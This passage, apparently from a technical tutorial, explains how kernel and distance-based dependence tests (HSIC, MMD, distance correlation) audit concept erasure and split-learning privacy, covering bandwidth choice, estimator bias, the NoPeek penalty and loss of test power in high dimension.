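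The permutation test largely solves the problem of scale, because the shuffled values shrink along with the real one, but some bandwidths still work better than others. As the sample grows, the threshold falls in proportion to 1/n while the estimate converges to the true HSIC. The last column below gives the sample size at which the true HSIC passes the 5% threshold, calculated from Gretton and colleagues' large-sample formula.

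| Bandwidth s | MMD² | HSIC | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.047 | about 10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.0097 | about 25 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.000025 | about 600 |

The usual rule, the *median heuristic*, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of data points. In the parity example that distance is 2, which is a reasonable bandwidth but not the best one. The formula for the Gaussian kernel also varies. Gretton and colleagues divide the squared distance by the squared bandwidth instead of by twice the squared bandwidth, which changes the MMD² under the same rule from 0.15 to 0.40. Readers can compare two reported values only if both reports state the formula.

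A very narrow kernel can fail too. Adding one noise coordinate to the parity example multiplies MMD² by 1/√(1 + 2/s²), which is 0.82 at s = 2 but 0.07 at s = 0.1. With the narrower kernel, the noise makes almost every pair of vectors look dissimilar, even pairs from the same group. Each further noise coordinate multiplies MMD² by the same factor, which is one reason kernel tests lose power in high dimension.

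Xu and colleagues describe the median heuristic as a reasonable first guess, but point out that for some data no bandwidth makes a Gaussian kernel work well. In their extreme example, X and Y are independent normal variables, and the fifteenth decimal place of Y is then replaced with that of X. The variables are now dependent, so HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is positive, but a test based on distances would need an enormous number of examples to detect the dependence. A kernel applied to the fifteenth digit alone would detect it easily. They therefore learn the kernel by training a network on one part of the data to maximise the ratio of estimated HSIC to its standard deviation, which largely determines the test's power. They then run the permutation test on the rest. An auditor who uses this method searches for the features most likely to expose the concept, much as someone training a probe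 does.

The bandwidth also matters when a developer uses HSIC to train an edit. Akbari and colleagues found stable results over a broad range of bandwidths, but narrower kernels led to more aggressive erasure. They attribute this to the narrower kernels' sensitivity to fine-grained correlations, some of which are spurious.

### Random Fourier features

The matrix K has n² entries. For 100,000 examples that is 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes in single precision. The mixture-of-waves formula reduces the memory needed by replacing the implicit features with *random Fourier features*, which are the values of cos(w·r) and sin(w·r) for D randomly drawn frequency vectors w. HSIC then becomes an ordinary sum of squared covariances, and memory grows with nD instead of n². *Sensitivity Maps* calls the result randomised HSIC. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) applies the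 same idea to independence tests. It also uses two alternatives, computing HSIC within blocks of the data and approximating the kernel matrix with a low-rank one (the Nyström method).

Akbari and colleagues used 2,500 or 6,000 random features in the first round of training and 1,500 in later ones. Each training step of their network on biographies encoded with BERT took about 0.18 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor. An exact kernel would have required small batches, and they report that approximate features on the full dataset consistently did better than that.

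The approximation has a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. With 1,500 frequencies, the approximate MMD² in the parity example is typically within about 3% of the exact value at s = 1 and 7% at s = 10. The approximation also loses the guarantee, because a fixed set of D frequencies compares the groups on only finitely many waves, and two different distributions can agree on all of them. This matters most after an erasure that minimised HSIC on those same frequencies, since it may have equalised the groups on few other waves. An auditor should therefore draw new frequencies, preferably at several bandwidths.

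### Erasing in feature space is not the same as making HSIC zero

Developers can use kernels to erase a concept Z from R in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to map R to its features φ(R) and erase the concept linearly from those features, as LEACE or R-LACE would from an ordinary vector. This only ensures that the edited features have equal group means, which defeats linear classifiers applied to those features. The other is to replace R with a new vector R̃ chosen so that the HSIC between R̃ and Z is zero, which makes R̃ independent of Z if the kernel is characteristic.

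In the parity example, linear erasure in the Gaussian feature space deletes the feature R₁R₂, the only one whose average differs between the groups. But R₁ and R₂ remain, and multiplying them recovers Z exactly. Making HSIC zero requires changing the vector itself, such as by setting R₂ to 0. Both groups then consist of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in equal proportions, and no function can tell them apart.

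Akbari and colleagues draw the same distinction, saying that linear erasure in feature space guarantees independence only if the features are approximately Gaussian. They designed their method, Obliviator, to reduce HSIC directly to zero.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested the first procedure on gender in GloVe word vectors. They hoped to find one kernel whose feature space contained all the gender information, so that erasing it there would stop every classifier from predicting gender. They tried linear, polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and sigmoid kernels, and two mixtures of these, one with equal weights and one with learned weights. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. The sigmoid kernel is the hyperbolic tangent of a scaled inner product.

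Their method first computes 1,024 Nyström features for each word, then uses R-LACE to remove one direction from them. The edited features may not correspond to any real word vector, so the last step trains a neural network to output ordinary 300-dimensional vectors whose features are close to the edited ones.

Before the erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. The table's second column gives the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the erasure, averaged over settings. The last three columns give the accuracy of classifiers that the erasure did not target: a polynomial and a Gaussian kernel with new settings, and a neural network with one hidden layer.

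| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

No kernel gave useful protection against the neural network. Even changing settings within the same kernel family undid the polynomial erasure, raising accuracy from 59% to 98%. Only linear and sigmoid classifiers, and to some extent the equal mixture, did poorly on vectors erased with other kernels. The sigmoid result is weak evidence of protection because, with the settings used, that classifier's kernel is almost exactly a linear kernel divided by 100.

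The averages in the second column also hide cases where the erasure failed against the kernel it targeted. For the Gaussian kernel, recovery rose from 49% at the widest bandwidth tested to 89% at the narrowest. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the edited features, it scored 50.59%, against 50.58% for always guessing the majority class. The gender information must therefore have re-entered between the edited features and the final test. This could be because the network reproduces the edited features with an average error of 1.8%, or because the final classifiers use the exact kernel instead of the 1,024-feature approximation.

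Other checks would not have revealed the problem. The score on a word-association test, which measures whether male and female names lie closer to scientific or artistic terms, fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one, yet the neural network recovered gender from the same vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the feature map, which changes with the kernel and its settings. Removing what makes gender linearly separable in one feature space therefore need not remove it in another. For example, they say the features of a quadratic kernel do not in general include those of the linear kernel, but this is true only if the quadratic kernel has no constant term. Their polynomial kernels did have one, which fits the finding that linear classifiers recovered little information about gender after polynomial erasure.

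All Gaussian kernels are characteristic, so if the final vectors had had an HSIC of zero with gender under any one bandwidth, they would have been independent of gender, and every other classifier would have failed too. Since a neural network reached 97%, their HSIC was above zero under every Gaussian kernel. The experiment is therefore evidence against linear erasure in a feature space, but it does not test how well an edit that drives HSIC itself towards zero would work.

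## Distance correlation

A kernel test requires a bandwidth, and an auditor who chooses a poor one may need many times more examples to detect the same dependence. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) proposed distance correlation, which has no bandwidth. It uses only the distances between pairs of examples and always lies between 0 and 1. Developers use it as a training penalty and as a score for leakage.

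### How to compute it

The calculation for n examples has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the representations of every pair of examples k and l, including each example paired with itself.
2. Double-centre these distances: subtract the mean of row k and the mean of column l, then add the overall mean. This is the same centring as in the HSIC estimate, and it gives a matrix A.
3. Do the same with the distances between the concept values, which gives a matrix B.
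4. Average the products A_kl · B_kl over all n² pairs. The result is the squared *distance covariance*, dCov²(R, Z).

Distance correlation rescales this number in the way that ordinary correlation rescales covariance:

dCor(R, Z)² = dCov²(R, Z) / √(dCov²(R, R) · dCov²(Z, Z)).

The parity example with d = 2 can be done by hand. In a sample containing each of the four points once, every row of distances between representations has mean 1.71, and every row of distances between labels has mean 0.5.

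| Pair | Number | Distance in R | Centred | Distance in Z | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point with itself | 4 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Two points of one group | 4 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.56 |
| Points of different groups | 8 | 2 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The average product is 0.146. The same calculation gives 1.086 for R with itself and 0.25 for Z with itself, so the distance correlation is √(0.146 / √(1.086 × 0.25)), or 0.53. These are also the population values, because the four points are equally likely.

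R determines Z exactly here, but their distance correlation is 0.53, so the value is not the fraction of the concept that R contains. If Z were the sign of R₁, R would still determine Z exactly, but the distance correlation would be 0.82. According to Székely and colleagues, the sample distance correlation is 1 only if one variable is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

### When zero means independence

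For a binary concept, distance covariance compares the two groups through their *energy distance*,

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X, X′, Y and Y′ are the same draws from the two groups as in the formula for MMD². In the parity example, the average distance is 2 between groups and √2 within a group. The energy distance is therefore 4 − 2√2, about 1.17. Multiplying it by 2p²(1 − p)², which is ⅛ here, gives the squared distance covariance of 0.146 again.

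Székely and colleagues proved that distance correlation is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, provided both have finite means. This holds because the energy distance, like the Gaussian kernel, compares the two groups on every wave exp(iw·R), although it weights each wave in proportion to 1/‖w‖^(d+1).

This weight has an infinite total, unlike the normal distribution that weights the waves of a Gaussian kernel. Székely and colleagues chose it deliberately, showing that with a finite total weight, shrinking both variables towards zero turns the normalised measure into the square of the ordinary correlation, which misses nonlinear dependence. With the infinite weight, shrinking both variables leaves the normalised measure unchanged.

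### The same test with a different kernel

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved the identity from the first section that makes distance covariance a special case of HSIC. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖).

Double-centring removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one of the two examples, and leaves −½ times the centred distance. HSIC multiplies two such matrices, one for R and one for Z, so it is a quarter of dCov². For a binary concept, the kernel on the labels reduces to zz′, the same kernel as in the previous section.

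A permutation test therefore gives the same p-value in either form. *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) extends this result to the bias-corrected estimates described below.

Distance correlation differs from HSIC with a Gaussian kernel mainly in how it handles scale. Dividing every coordinate by 10 leaves distance correlation unchanged but sharply reduces HSIC with a fixed bandwidth. On the four parity points, the distance kernel weights the features R₁, R₂ and R₁R₂ in the same proportions as a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of about 1.5, which is reasonable, though not the best. With four copies of each point, or sixteen examples, the permutation test detects the dependence at p = 0.03. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 needed twelve examples.

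An auditor who wants more sensitivity to fine detail can raise the distances to a power below 1. Sejdinovic and colleagues compared several powers on two artificial benchmarks, one of them with rapidly oscillating dependence. Distance covariance did better than a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth on the oscillating data and worse on the other benchmark. Powers below 1 did better than the standard power of 1 on both. They conclude that the power acts much like a bandwidth, so the standard measure still involves this choice, with the power fixed at 1. At a power of 2, the measure detects only differences in group means, so it is zero on the parity example.

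Distance correlation is still sensitive to the *relative* scale of the coordinates. In the parity example, dividing only R₂ by 10 lowers the distance correlation from 0.53 to 0.22, and dividing R₂ by 100 lowers it to 0.07, although the two coordinates still determine Z exactly. Székely and colleagues define a variant that whitens the variables first, which would restore the value to 0.53, but whitening a sample requires more examples than coordinates.

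Distance correlation also requires finite means, whereas a Gaussian kernel is bounded and works for any distribution. This requirement rarely matters in theory because activations in a real network are finite. In practice, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate every distance and hide dependence in the rest.

### The ordinary estimate is biased upwards

Like the simpler HSIC estimate, the average in step 4 is almost always positive, even under independence. The entry for each example paired with itself is negative in both matrices, so these n products are positive and raise the average. Under independence, the estimate of dCov² averages about 1/n times the product of the mean distances in R and Z.

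The bias is worst when the representation has many more coordinates than the sample has examples. *Distance-based and RKHS-based dependence metrics in high dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the coordinates do not depend too strongly on each other, all distances between different examples become nearly equal as the dimension grows. If they all equal τ, double-centring gives a matrix with −τ(1 − 1/n) on the diagonal and τ/n everywhere else. When both variables are high-dimensional, their matrices are therefore nearly multiples of each other, and the estimated distance correlation is close to 1 even if the variables are independent.

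For a binary concept the limit is lower. Inserting the same matrix into the formula gives

estimated dCor = (n − 1)^(−1/4),

whatever the share of each class. That is 0.32 for 100 examples. An auditor who expected a value near zero would wrongly reject a representation that carries no information about the concept.

The bias can also make an edit look successful. In the parity example with 768 coordinates, the representation determines the concept, but the true distance correlation is only about 0.005 because the noise coordinates dominate the distances. The ordinary estimate is about 0.31 with 100 examples, 0.17 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000. A developer who measured the representation on 100 examples before an edit and on 10,000 afterwards would report a large drop, even if the edit did nothing.

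A corrected estimate replaces the double-centring. For two different examples k and l, with distance a_kl, the new entry is

a_kl − (sum of row k)/(n − 2) − (sum of column l)/(n − 2) + (sum of all distances)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The diagonal entries are zero, and the sum of the products is divided by n(n − 3) instead of n². The expected value of this estimate is the true dCov², so the estimate can be negative. If all distances are equal, every entry is zero.

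A permutation test works with either estimate, because the bias affects the shuffled values as much as the real one. Székely and colleagues simulated independent five-dimensional variables with 25 to 100 examples. At a 10% threshold, their permutation test, based on the ordinary estimate, falsely detected dependence in 9.6% to 10.7% of samples. An auditor should therefore report the p-value, the corrected estimate and the sample size.

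### NoPeek

The best-known safety application is in *split learning*, where a client runs the first layers of a network on its own data and sends only the activations to a server, which runs most or all of the remaining layers. A hospital could then help train a model without sending out its images. But the server may be able to reconstruct the images from the activations. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, tried to prevent this by training the network to minimise

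α₁ · dCor(X, R) + α₂ · cross-entropy,

where X is the raw input and R the activations that the client sends. The cross-entropy term keeps the network accurate on its task, and the two weights set the trade-off. The quantity to hide is now the whole input instead of a single concept.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), faces (UTKFace) and retinal scans. They measured protection by training another network to reconstruct the inputs from the activations and comparing the reconstructions with and without the penalty.

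In one reported comparison, distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22 with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On a dataset of faces, the network kept an accuracy of 0.82, while adding enough uniform noise to prevent reconstruction reduced accuracy to chance. Most reconstructed faces were unidentifiable and resembled the dataset's average face.

The evidence on reconstruction is mostly visual. For the faces, Vepakomma and colleagues also report a larger average pixel error with the penalty, but they caution that this error doesn't account for the meaning of an image. On CIFAR-10 they judged the results by eye, and the reconstructions were imperfect even without the penalty. On the retinal scans, fine blood vessels disappeared both with and without the penalty, though more so with it.

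The fall from 0.6 to 0.22 is also hard to interpret. The published code uses the ordinary estimate, so both numbers include a bias that depends on how the activations are distributed as well as on the sample size. Suppose 100 inputs are all about equally far apart, and the activations are independent of them. The estimate is near 1 if the activations are also spread over many dimensions, but 0.32 if they take only two values. Training can therefore lower the estimate partly by grouping the activations into a few clusters.

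In a further experiment, Vepakomma and colleagues penalised distance correlation between the activations and one attribute, race. They then tried to reconstruct the images, with poor results. A claim to have removed race requires evidence that a probe cannot predict it from the activations, and poor reconstructions do not show this.

### Why a low value is not a bound

If the distance correlation between a representation and its input is exactly zero, it is impossible to reconstruct the input or infer anything about it from the representation. Three constructed cases show that a small positive value does not rule out either reconstruction or inference.

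Suppose the client sends an exact copy of its image a random 1% of the time and otherwise sends an unrelated image from the same distribution. The squared distance covariance is then 0.01² times its value for perfect copies, so the distance correlation is only 0.01, even though one image in a hundred leaks completely. The measure averages over all pairs of inputs, so it can be tiny even when some people have no protection.

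Distance correlation can also be small when every input is recoverable. Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and the client replaces it with another number using a fixed, randomly chosen one-to-one table. The distance correlation is typically about 0.05, because nearby inputs are no longer mapped to nearby numbers. Yet anyone who learns the table can reconstruct every input exactly. This is an extreme case, since real networks are smoother than a random table, but the definition of distance correlation allows milder versions.

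The rescaled parity example shows that someone can infer a property from a representation despite a low distance correlation. The representation's distance correlation with the concept is 0.07, but it still allows a reader to determine the concept without error. A property of an image can be just as easy to read while contributing little to the distances between images.

### Later assessments

In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) studied a server that does not follow the training protocol, which is a stronger attacker than the one in NoPeek's evaluation. They closely reconstructed clients' private training data and inferred attributes of it, and they report that defences proposed for split learning did not prevent this. A penalty that works against a server that only observes may therefore fail against one that interferes with training.

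NoPeek has done better than some of its rivals in newer evaluations. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) tested it and two other defences, DISCO and Siamese, against a recent reconstruction method. NoPeek remained effective "to some extent", while the other two offered little resistance. The study split the network at three places but compared the defences only at the earliest, so the result is weak evidence about activations from deeper layers.

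Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, describe distance correlation as easy to compute but say it gives no lower bound on an attacker's error. They cite earlier experiments in which it correlated strongly with reconstruction success. They also compared leakage measures at four split points in each of two networks. The measures disagreed with each other, and the authors' own measure tracked reconstruction error most closely. Distance correlation may therefore help a developer rank similar versions of one model, but it does not provide a threshold below which a model is safe.

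Measuring reconstruction directly is also difficult because measures of its quality can disagree. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) tested a different defence, which sends a random low-dimensional projection of the activations. The paper evaluated it with attacks because reducing the dimension provides no formal guarantee. Without a defence, reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images scored 0.83 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The projection lowered this to 0.52, and adding a moderate penalty on differences within each class lowered it to 0.37. Making that penalty ten times stronger raised structural similarity to 0.53, but a measure of perceptual difference indicated that the reconstructions had become worse.

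## What a test that finds nothing shows: sample size and dimension

If a permutation test on HSIC or distance correlation gives a p-value of 0.4, about 40% of the shuffled datasets showed at least as much dependence as the real one, so the auditor has no evidence that the representation R contains the concept Z. This result is good evidence that R lacks Z only if the test has high *power*, which is the probability that it detects a dependence of a given kind when one exists. Power depends on the number of examples n, the number of coordinates d and the form of the dependence.

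### No sample can rule out every dependence

Suppose R has a continuous distribution. Divide the space of vectors into M cells that R is equally likely to land in, and toss a fair coin for each cell. Let Z be the result of the toss for the cell that contains R. Anyone who knows the results of all the tosses can determine Z from R without error.

An auditor without the table sees only n examples. If they all fall in different cells, their concept values are n separate coin tosses, exactly as they would be if Z had nothing to do with R. The probability that any two examples share a cell is at most n(n − 1)/2M. Now take any test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of samples when R and Z are independent. Averaged over all possible tables, its power is at most

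5% + n(n − 1)/2M.

So for at least one table, the test's power must be no higher than this limit. With 10,000 examples and 10 billion cells, the limit is 5.5%, barely above what an auditor would achieve by ignoring the data and reporting dependence 5% of the time.

This argument applies to every test, including those based on characteristic kernels. Xu and colleagues point out that a test with any reasonable kernel will detect any fixed dependence given enough examples. But the number needed varies with the dependence, and no single number is enough for every dependence.

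In the example with the fifteenth decimal place, the dependence is in very fine detail. In high dimension, the cells can be coarse. Cutting 34 independent coordinates at their medians gives 2³⁴ cells, about 17 billion, so a test can miss a concept that depends only on which of those coordinates are above their medians. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that with a fixed sample size, no test can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional vectors. The cell argument proves this for a binary concept and independent continuous coordinates.

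Every claim of absence based on a sample therefore assumes something about how Z could depend on R, usually some form of smoothness, such as that similar vectors have similar probabilities of Z = 1. This is often reasonable, because nobody has deliberately scattered gender over billions of cells, and an attacker who has to learn from examples faces the same limit as the auditor. It is a poor assumption if someone designed the dependence and gave the table to an accomplice.

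### Failing to find dependence is not the same as bounding it

For large samples, Xu and colleagues give the approximate power of a test based on HSIC:

power ≈ Φ(√n · HSIC/σ − t/(√n · σ)).

Here HSIC is the true value, σ is the standard deviation of the estimate multiplied by √n, t is the test's threshold multiplied by n, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As n grows, the ratio HSIC/σ determines how fast the power rises. An auditor knows neither quantity in advance, so they have to specify the dependence for which they are stating the power. They can check the test by adding a weak artificial signal to the representation and counting how often the test detects it.

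An upper confidence bound is more direct. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, and a fixed probe predicts gender correctly for 51% of a new sample.

| People in the new sample | p-value against chance | Upper 95% bound on the probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 52% |

The sample of 100 gives the highest p-value but the least information about the probe. In an *equivalence test*, a small sample no longer makes it easier to pass. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, say an accuracy of 55%, and certifies the representation only if the upper bound on the probe's accuracy is below it. The sample of 100 then fails and the other two pass. With 10,000 people, the auditor can report both that gender leaks and that this probe predicts it only slightly better than chance. An auditor who tests independence within subgroups, as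 some fairness criteria require, has fewer examples in each and so gets wider bounds.

The bound in the table covers only one probe. A bound on HSIC would cover a whole family of functions, but it takes far more data. Xu and colleagues prove one for an estimator that compares the real pairs of R and Z with a single shuffled copy. For kernels that never exceed 1, the estimate is within

(17/√n) · (3.19 + 1/√n)

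of the true HSIC with probability at least 95%. In the parity example with two coordinates and a bandwidth of 1, HSIC is 0.047. About 1.3 million examples are necessary before the margin of error shrinks to that value, whereas a permutation test can detect the same dependence with about ten. The constants in such guarantees are pessimistic, and a bound based on the estimated σ would be much tighter. However, the normal approximation behind it fails near independence, where σ falls to zero.

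Even a tight upper bound on HSIC would not limit what a reader can learn, since mutual information can be high when HSIC is small. Xu and colleagues prove that with these kernels, half of HSIC is a *lower* bound on mutual information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the parity example, this bound is 0.03 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit. A margin is easier to interpret if it refers to what a reader could do with the representation, such as predict the concept with a certain accuracy.

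### Why distance and kernel tests become nearly linear

In high dimension, the distances between points can become nearly equal, which biases distance correlation and also reduces the test's power. The squared distance between two independent draws of a d-dimensional vector is a sum of d terms. If the coordinates have similar variances and depend only weakly on each other, the mean of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. With 768 independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 78, or 5% of the mean.

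Over such a narrow range, the square root is almost a straight line:

‖X − X′‖ ≈ τ(1 + L/2), where L = (‖X − X′‖² − τ²)/τ².

The error is of order L². Since ‖X − X′‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖X′‖² − 2X·X′, double-centring leaves only the inner product X·X′ (the linear kernel), multiplied by −1/τ. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth close to τ is also a smooth function of distance, so it becomes nearly linear in the same way.

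Zhu and colleagues apply this expansion to two long vectors X and Y, with average squared distances τ_X² and τ_Y². They show that the corrected estimate of squared distance covariance is approximately

(1/(τ_X τ_Y)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cov²(Xᵢ, Yⱼ),

where cov² stands for an unbiased estimate of the squared covariance. HSIC with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel and the median bandwidth is approximately a constant times the same sum. The error becomes negligible as both dimensions grow, provided that the sample size stays fixed or grows much more slowly. In this limit, both measures detect only linear dependence between individual coordinates.

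Their simulations show how early the effect can begin. Each coordinate of X was standard normal, and the matching coordinate of Y was its square. X therefore determined Y, but no coordinate of X correlated with any coordinate of Y. The table gives the power of permutation tests with 60 examples and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Coordinates in each vector | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian | HSIC, Laplace |
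|---|---|---|---|
| 5, independent | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 30, independent | 34.6% | 36.1% | 77.9% |
| 30, neighbours correlated at 0.7 | 82.4% | 91.8% | 100% |

NoPeek is a training penalty that lowers the distance correlation between an image and the activations a client sends. If the theorem applied to NoPeek, the penalty would discourage little more than linear dependence. But neighbouring pixels correlate strongly, so the approximation may be poor for images.

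### The same problem with a binary concept

A binary concept needs a separate theorem because it is not a long vector. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) studies permutation tests that compare two groups of vectors using energy distance or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the straight-line approximation, these tests depend only on average squared distances. Within a group, the average squared distance is twice the total variance (the sum of the coordinates' variances). Between groups, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the group means. The tests therefore detect differences in means and in total variance. Chakraborty and Zhang reach the same conclusion for energy distance.

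Zhu and Shao assume weakly dependent coordinates and a bandwidth that grows in proportion to √d, as it does under the median rule. Suppose the squared distance between the group means and the difference in total variance are both small compared with √(d/(n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. If the sample size grows with d, but slowly enough, the tests' power falls to the false-alarm rate or below. If the sample size is fixed, the power falls this low when the group covariances are also nearly the same, but the tests may keep some power when the covariances differ more.

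In one simulation, the vectors had 500 coordinates and the groups had 70 and 30 members. In one group, all coordinates were standard normal. In the other, a share were instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives the same mean and variance. Raising this share did not help the Euclidean energy distance or the Gaussian and Laplace MMD tests tell the groups apart, though a person could classify a vector by checking whether any entries are exactly 1 or −1.

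### The parity example with 768 coordinates

The parity example meets Zhu and Shao's conditions for a test to have no useful power. The two groups have equal means and variances, and their covariances differ only for the pair R₁ and R₂. With d − 2 noise coordinates, the discrepancy under a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth s is

MMD² = (1 − exp(−2/s²))² · (1 + 2/s²)^(−(d − 2)/2).

The median rule sets s² to about 2d. MMD² then falls from about 0.15 at d = 2 to about 0.000001 at d = 768. Most of this fall comes from the first factor, which shrinks because the kernel gets wider and so closer to linear. The noise factor is still 0.61 at d = 768.

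The shuffled values shrink too, so power does not depend only on the size of MMD². The next table compares MMD² with the spread of its corrected estimate under independence, using a normal approximation and groups of equal size. The median rule gives a bandwidth of about 39.

| Examples | Power at s = 39 | Power at s = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 7% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 51% | over 99% |

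An auditor using the median rule with 10,000 examples would detect no dependence 93% of the time, even though the representation determines the concept. Distance covariance would do about as badly, because in high dimension it gives R₁R₂ almost the same weight relative to the single coordinates as the median-rule kernel does.

An auditor who suspected an interaction between two coordinates could instead correlate each of the 295,000 products of two coordinates with Z. About 30 examples would be enough to identify R₁R₂, even after correcting for the number of products tried. This case is hard for general-purpose tests because they spread their power over very many possible dependences.

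### Whether the assumptions fit neural representations

Real audits usually have more examples than the theorems cover. For coordinates that depend only on their near neighbours, Zhu and Shao's result for growing samples requires the product of the group sizes to be small compared with the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates, each group must have well under 28 examples, so the result doesn't cover an audit with thousands.

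Some tests are proven to detect more when samples are larger. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) cites a proof that a rescaled distance correlation detects all nonlinear dependence between two vectors if their dimension is small compared with the square root of the sample size. For 768 coordinates, that requires far more than 590,000 samples. The paper itself proves that in moderately high dimension, an MMD test can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features. Many audits fall between these two ranges, where the parity calculation shows that a test can still have almost no power.

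The assumption of weak dependence between coordinates is also doubtful, because the coordinates of a neural representation usually correlate strongly. For a Gaussian vector, the average of L² is 2 divided by the *effective dimension*,

(sum of the eigenvalues of Σ)² / (sum of their squares),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. With 768 independent coordinates of equal variance, the effective dimension is 768. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, it is much lower, distances vary more, and the straight-line approximation is worse. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation with correlated neighbours, the 30 coordinates of X have an effective dimension of about 11. This helps to explain why the power of Gaussian HSIC was 92% there and only 36% with independent coordinates.

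But a low effective dimension does not guarantee good power. If the parity example has only ten noise coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 10, the effective dimension is about 10, yet R₁ and R₂ contribute almost nothing to the distances. With the median rule, the auditor would need about 1.5 million examples for a 50% chance of detecting the dependence. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first would reduce this to about 200. Strong correlations therefore make a kernel test more sensitive to concepts in high-variance directions but can make it less sensitive to concepts in other directions.

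Tests can detect an obvious difference between groups even in high dimension. Zhu and Shao also compared light spectra of strawberry purees with those of other or adulterated purees, using 235 measurements per sample. All the tests had very high power with relatively few examples.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to compute the dependence separately for each coordinate and add up the results. Zhu and colleagues did this with both distance covariance and HSIC. In the simulation with squares, this raised power to 100% with 60 examples and 30 independent coordinates. But it noticeably reduced power to detect linear dependence in small samples. With ten observations and 30 coordinates, power fell from about 94% to 85% for distance covariance and from about 94% to 65% for Gaussian HSIC.

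A more serious problem is that the sum can be zero when R and Z are dependent. In the parity example, each coordinate is independent of Z, so the sum is zero and a larger sample does not help. The same is true of energy distance computed from the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which Zhu and Shao recommend for high dimension. They defend it as a way to look for differences in single coordinates before looking for interactions. That order suits an exploratory study, but an auditor who stops after the first step has not tested for interactions.

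Chakraborty and Zhang put the coordinates into groups and measure dependence within each group, so their test can detect interactions between coordinates that share a group. The computation grows only linearly with d, and the test needs no shuffling. But the test's success depends on the grouping. If an auditor divided 768 coordinates at random into 24 groups of 32, R₁ and R₂ would share a group only about 4% of the time.

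A smaller bandwidth keeps the kernel characteristic and can make the test much more powerful. In the parity example with 768 coordinates, reducing s from 39 to 6 cuts the sample needed for 50% power from about 99,000 to 3,400. But the best bandwidth depends on the unknown dependence, and an auditor who tries several has to correct for the number tried.

By Gao and Shao's count, a permutation test multiplies the computation by the number of shuffles. They replace the shuffling with a normal approximation that becomes more accurate as the dimension grows. An auditor with enough memory can avoid most of the extra computation by storing the distances between examples and shuffling only the labels.

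### Learned kernels and neural dependence statistics

Xu and colleagues build the learned kernels mentioned earlier by passing each vector through a neural network and applying a Gaussian kernel to the output. They add a small multiple of a Gaussian kernel on the original vector, which keeps the combined kernel characteristic even if the network discards information.

One of their experiments closely resembles the parity example. Two variables had a correlation of +0.5 in half of the cases and −0.5 in the other half, so they were dependent but uncorrelated overall. The remaining coordinates were noise. With four coordinates in total, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected the dependence reliably at reasonable sample sizes. It performed poorly with 10 or 15 coordinates, where the learned kernel needed many fewer test examples. In another experiment, the variables were a simulated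 rat's head direction and the activity of eight grid cells, neurons that respond to the animal's position. Even a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth did poorly, while the learned kernel did well.

These comparisons used large training sets. When Xu and colleagues counted the training examples toward each method's sample size, the learned kernels did better on large datasets, but some tests that used all the data without training did better on small ones.

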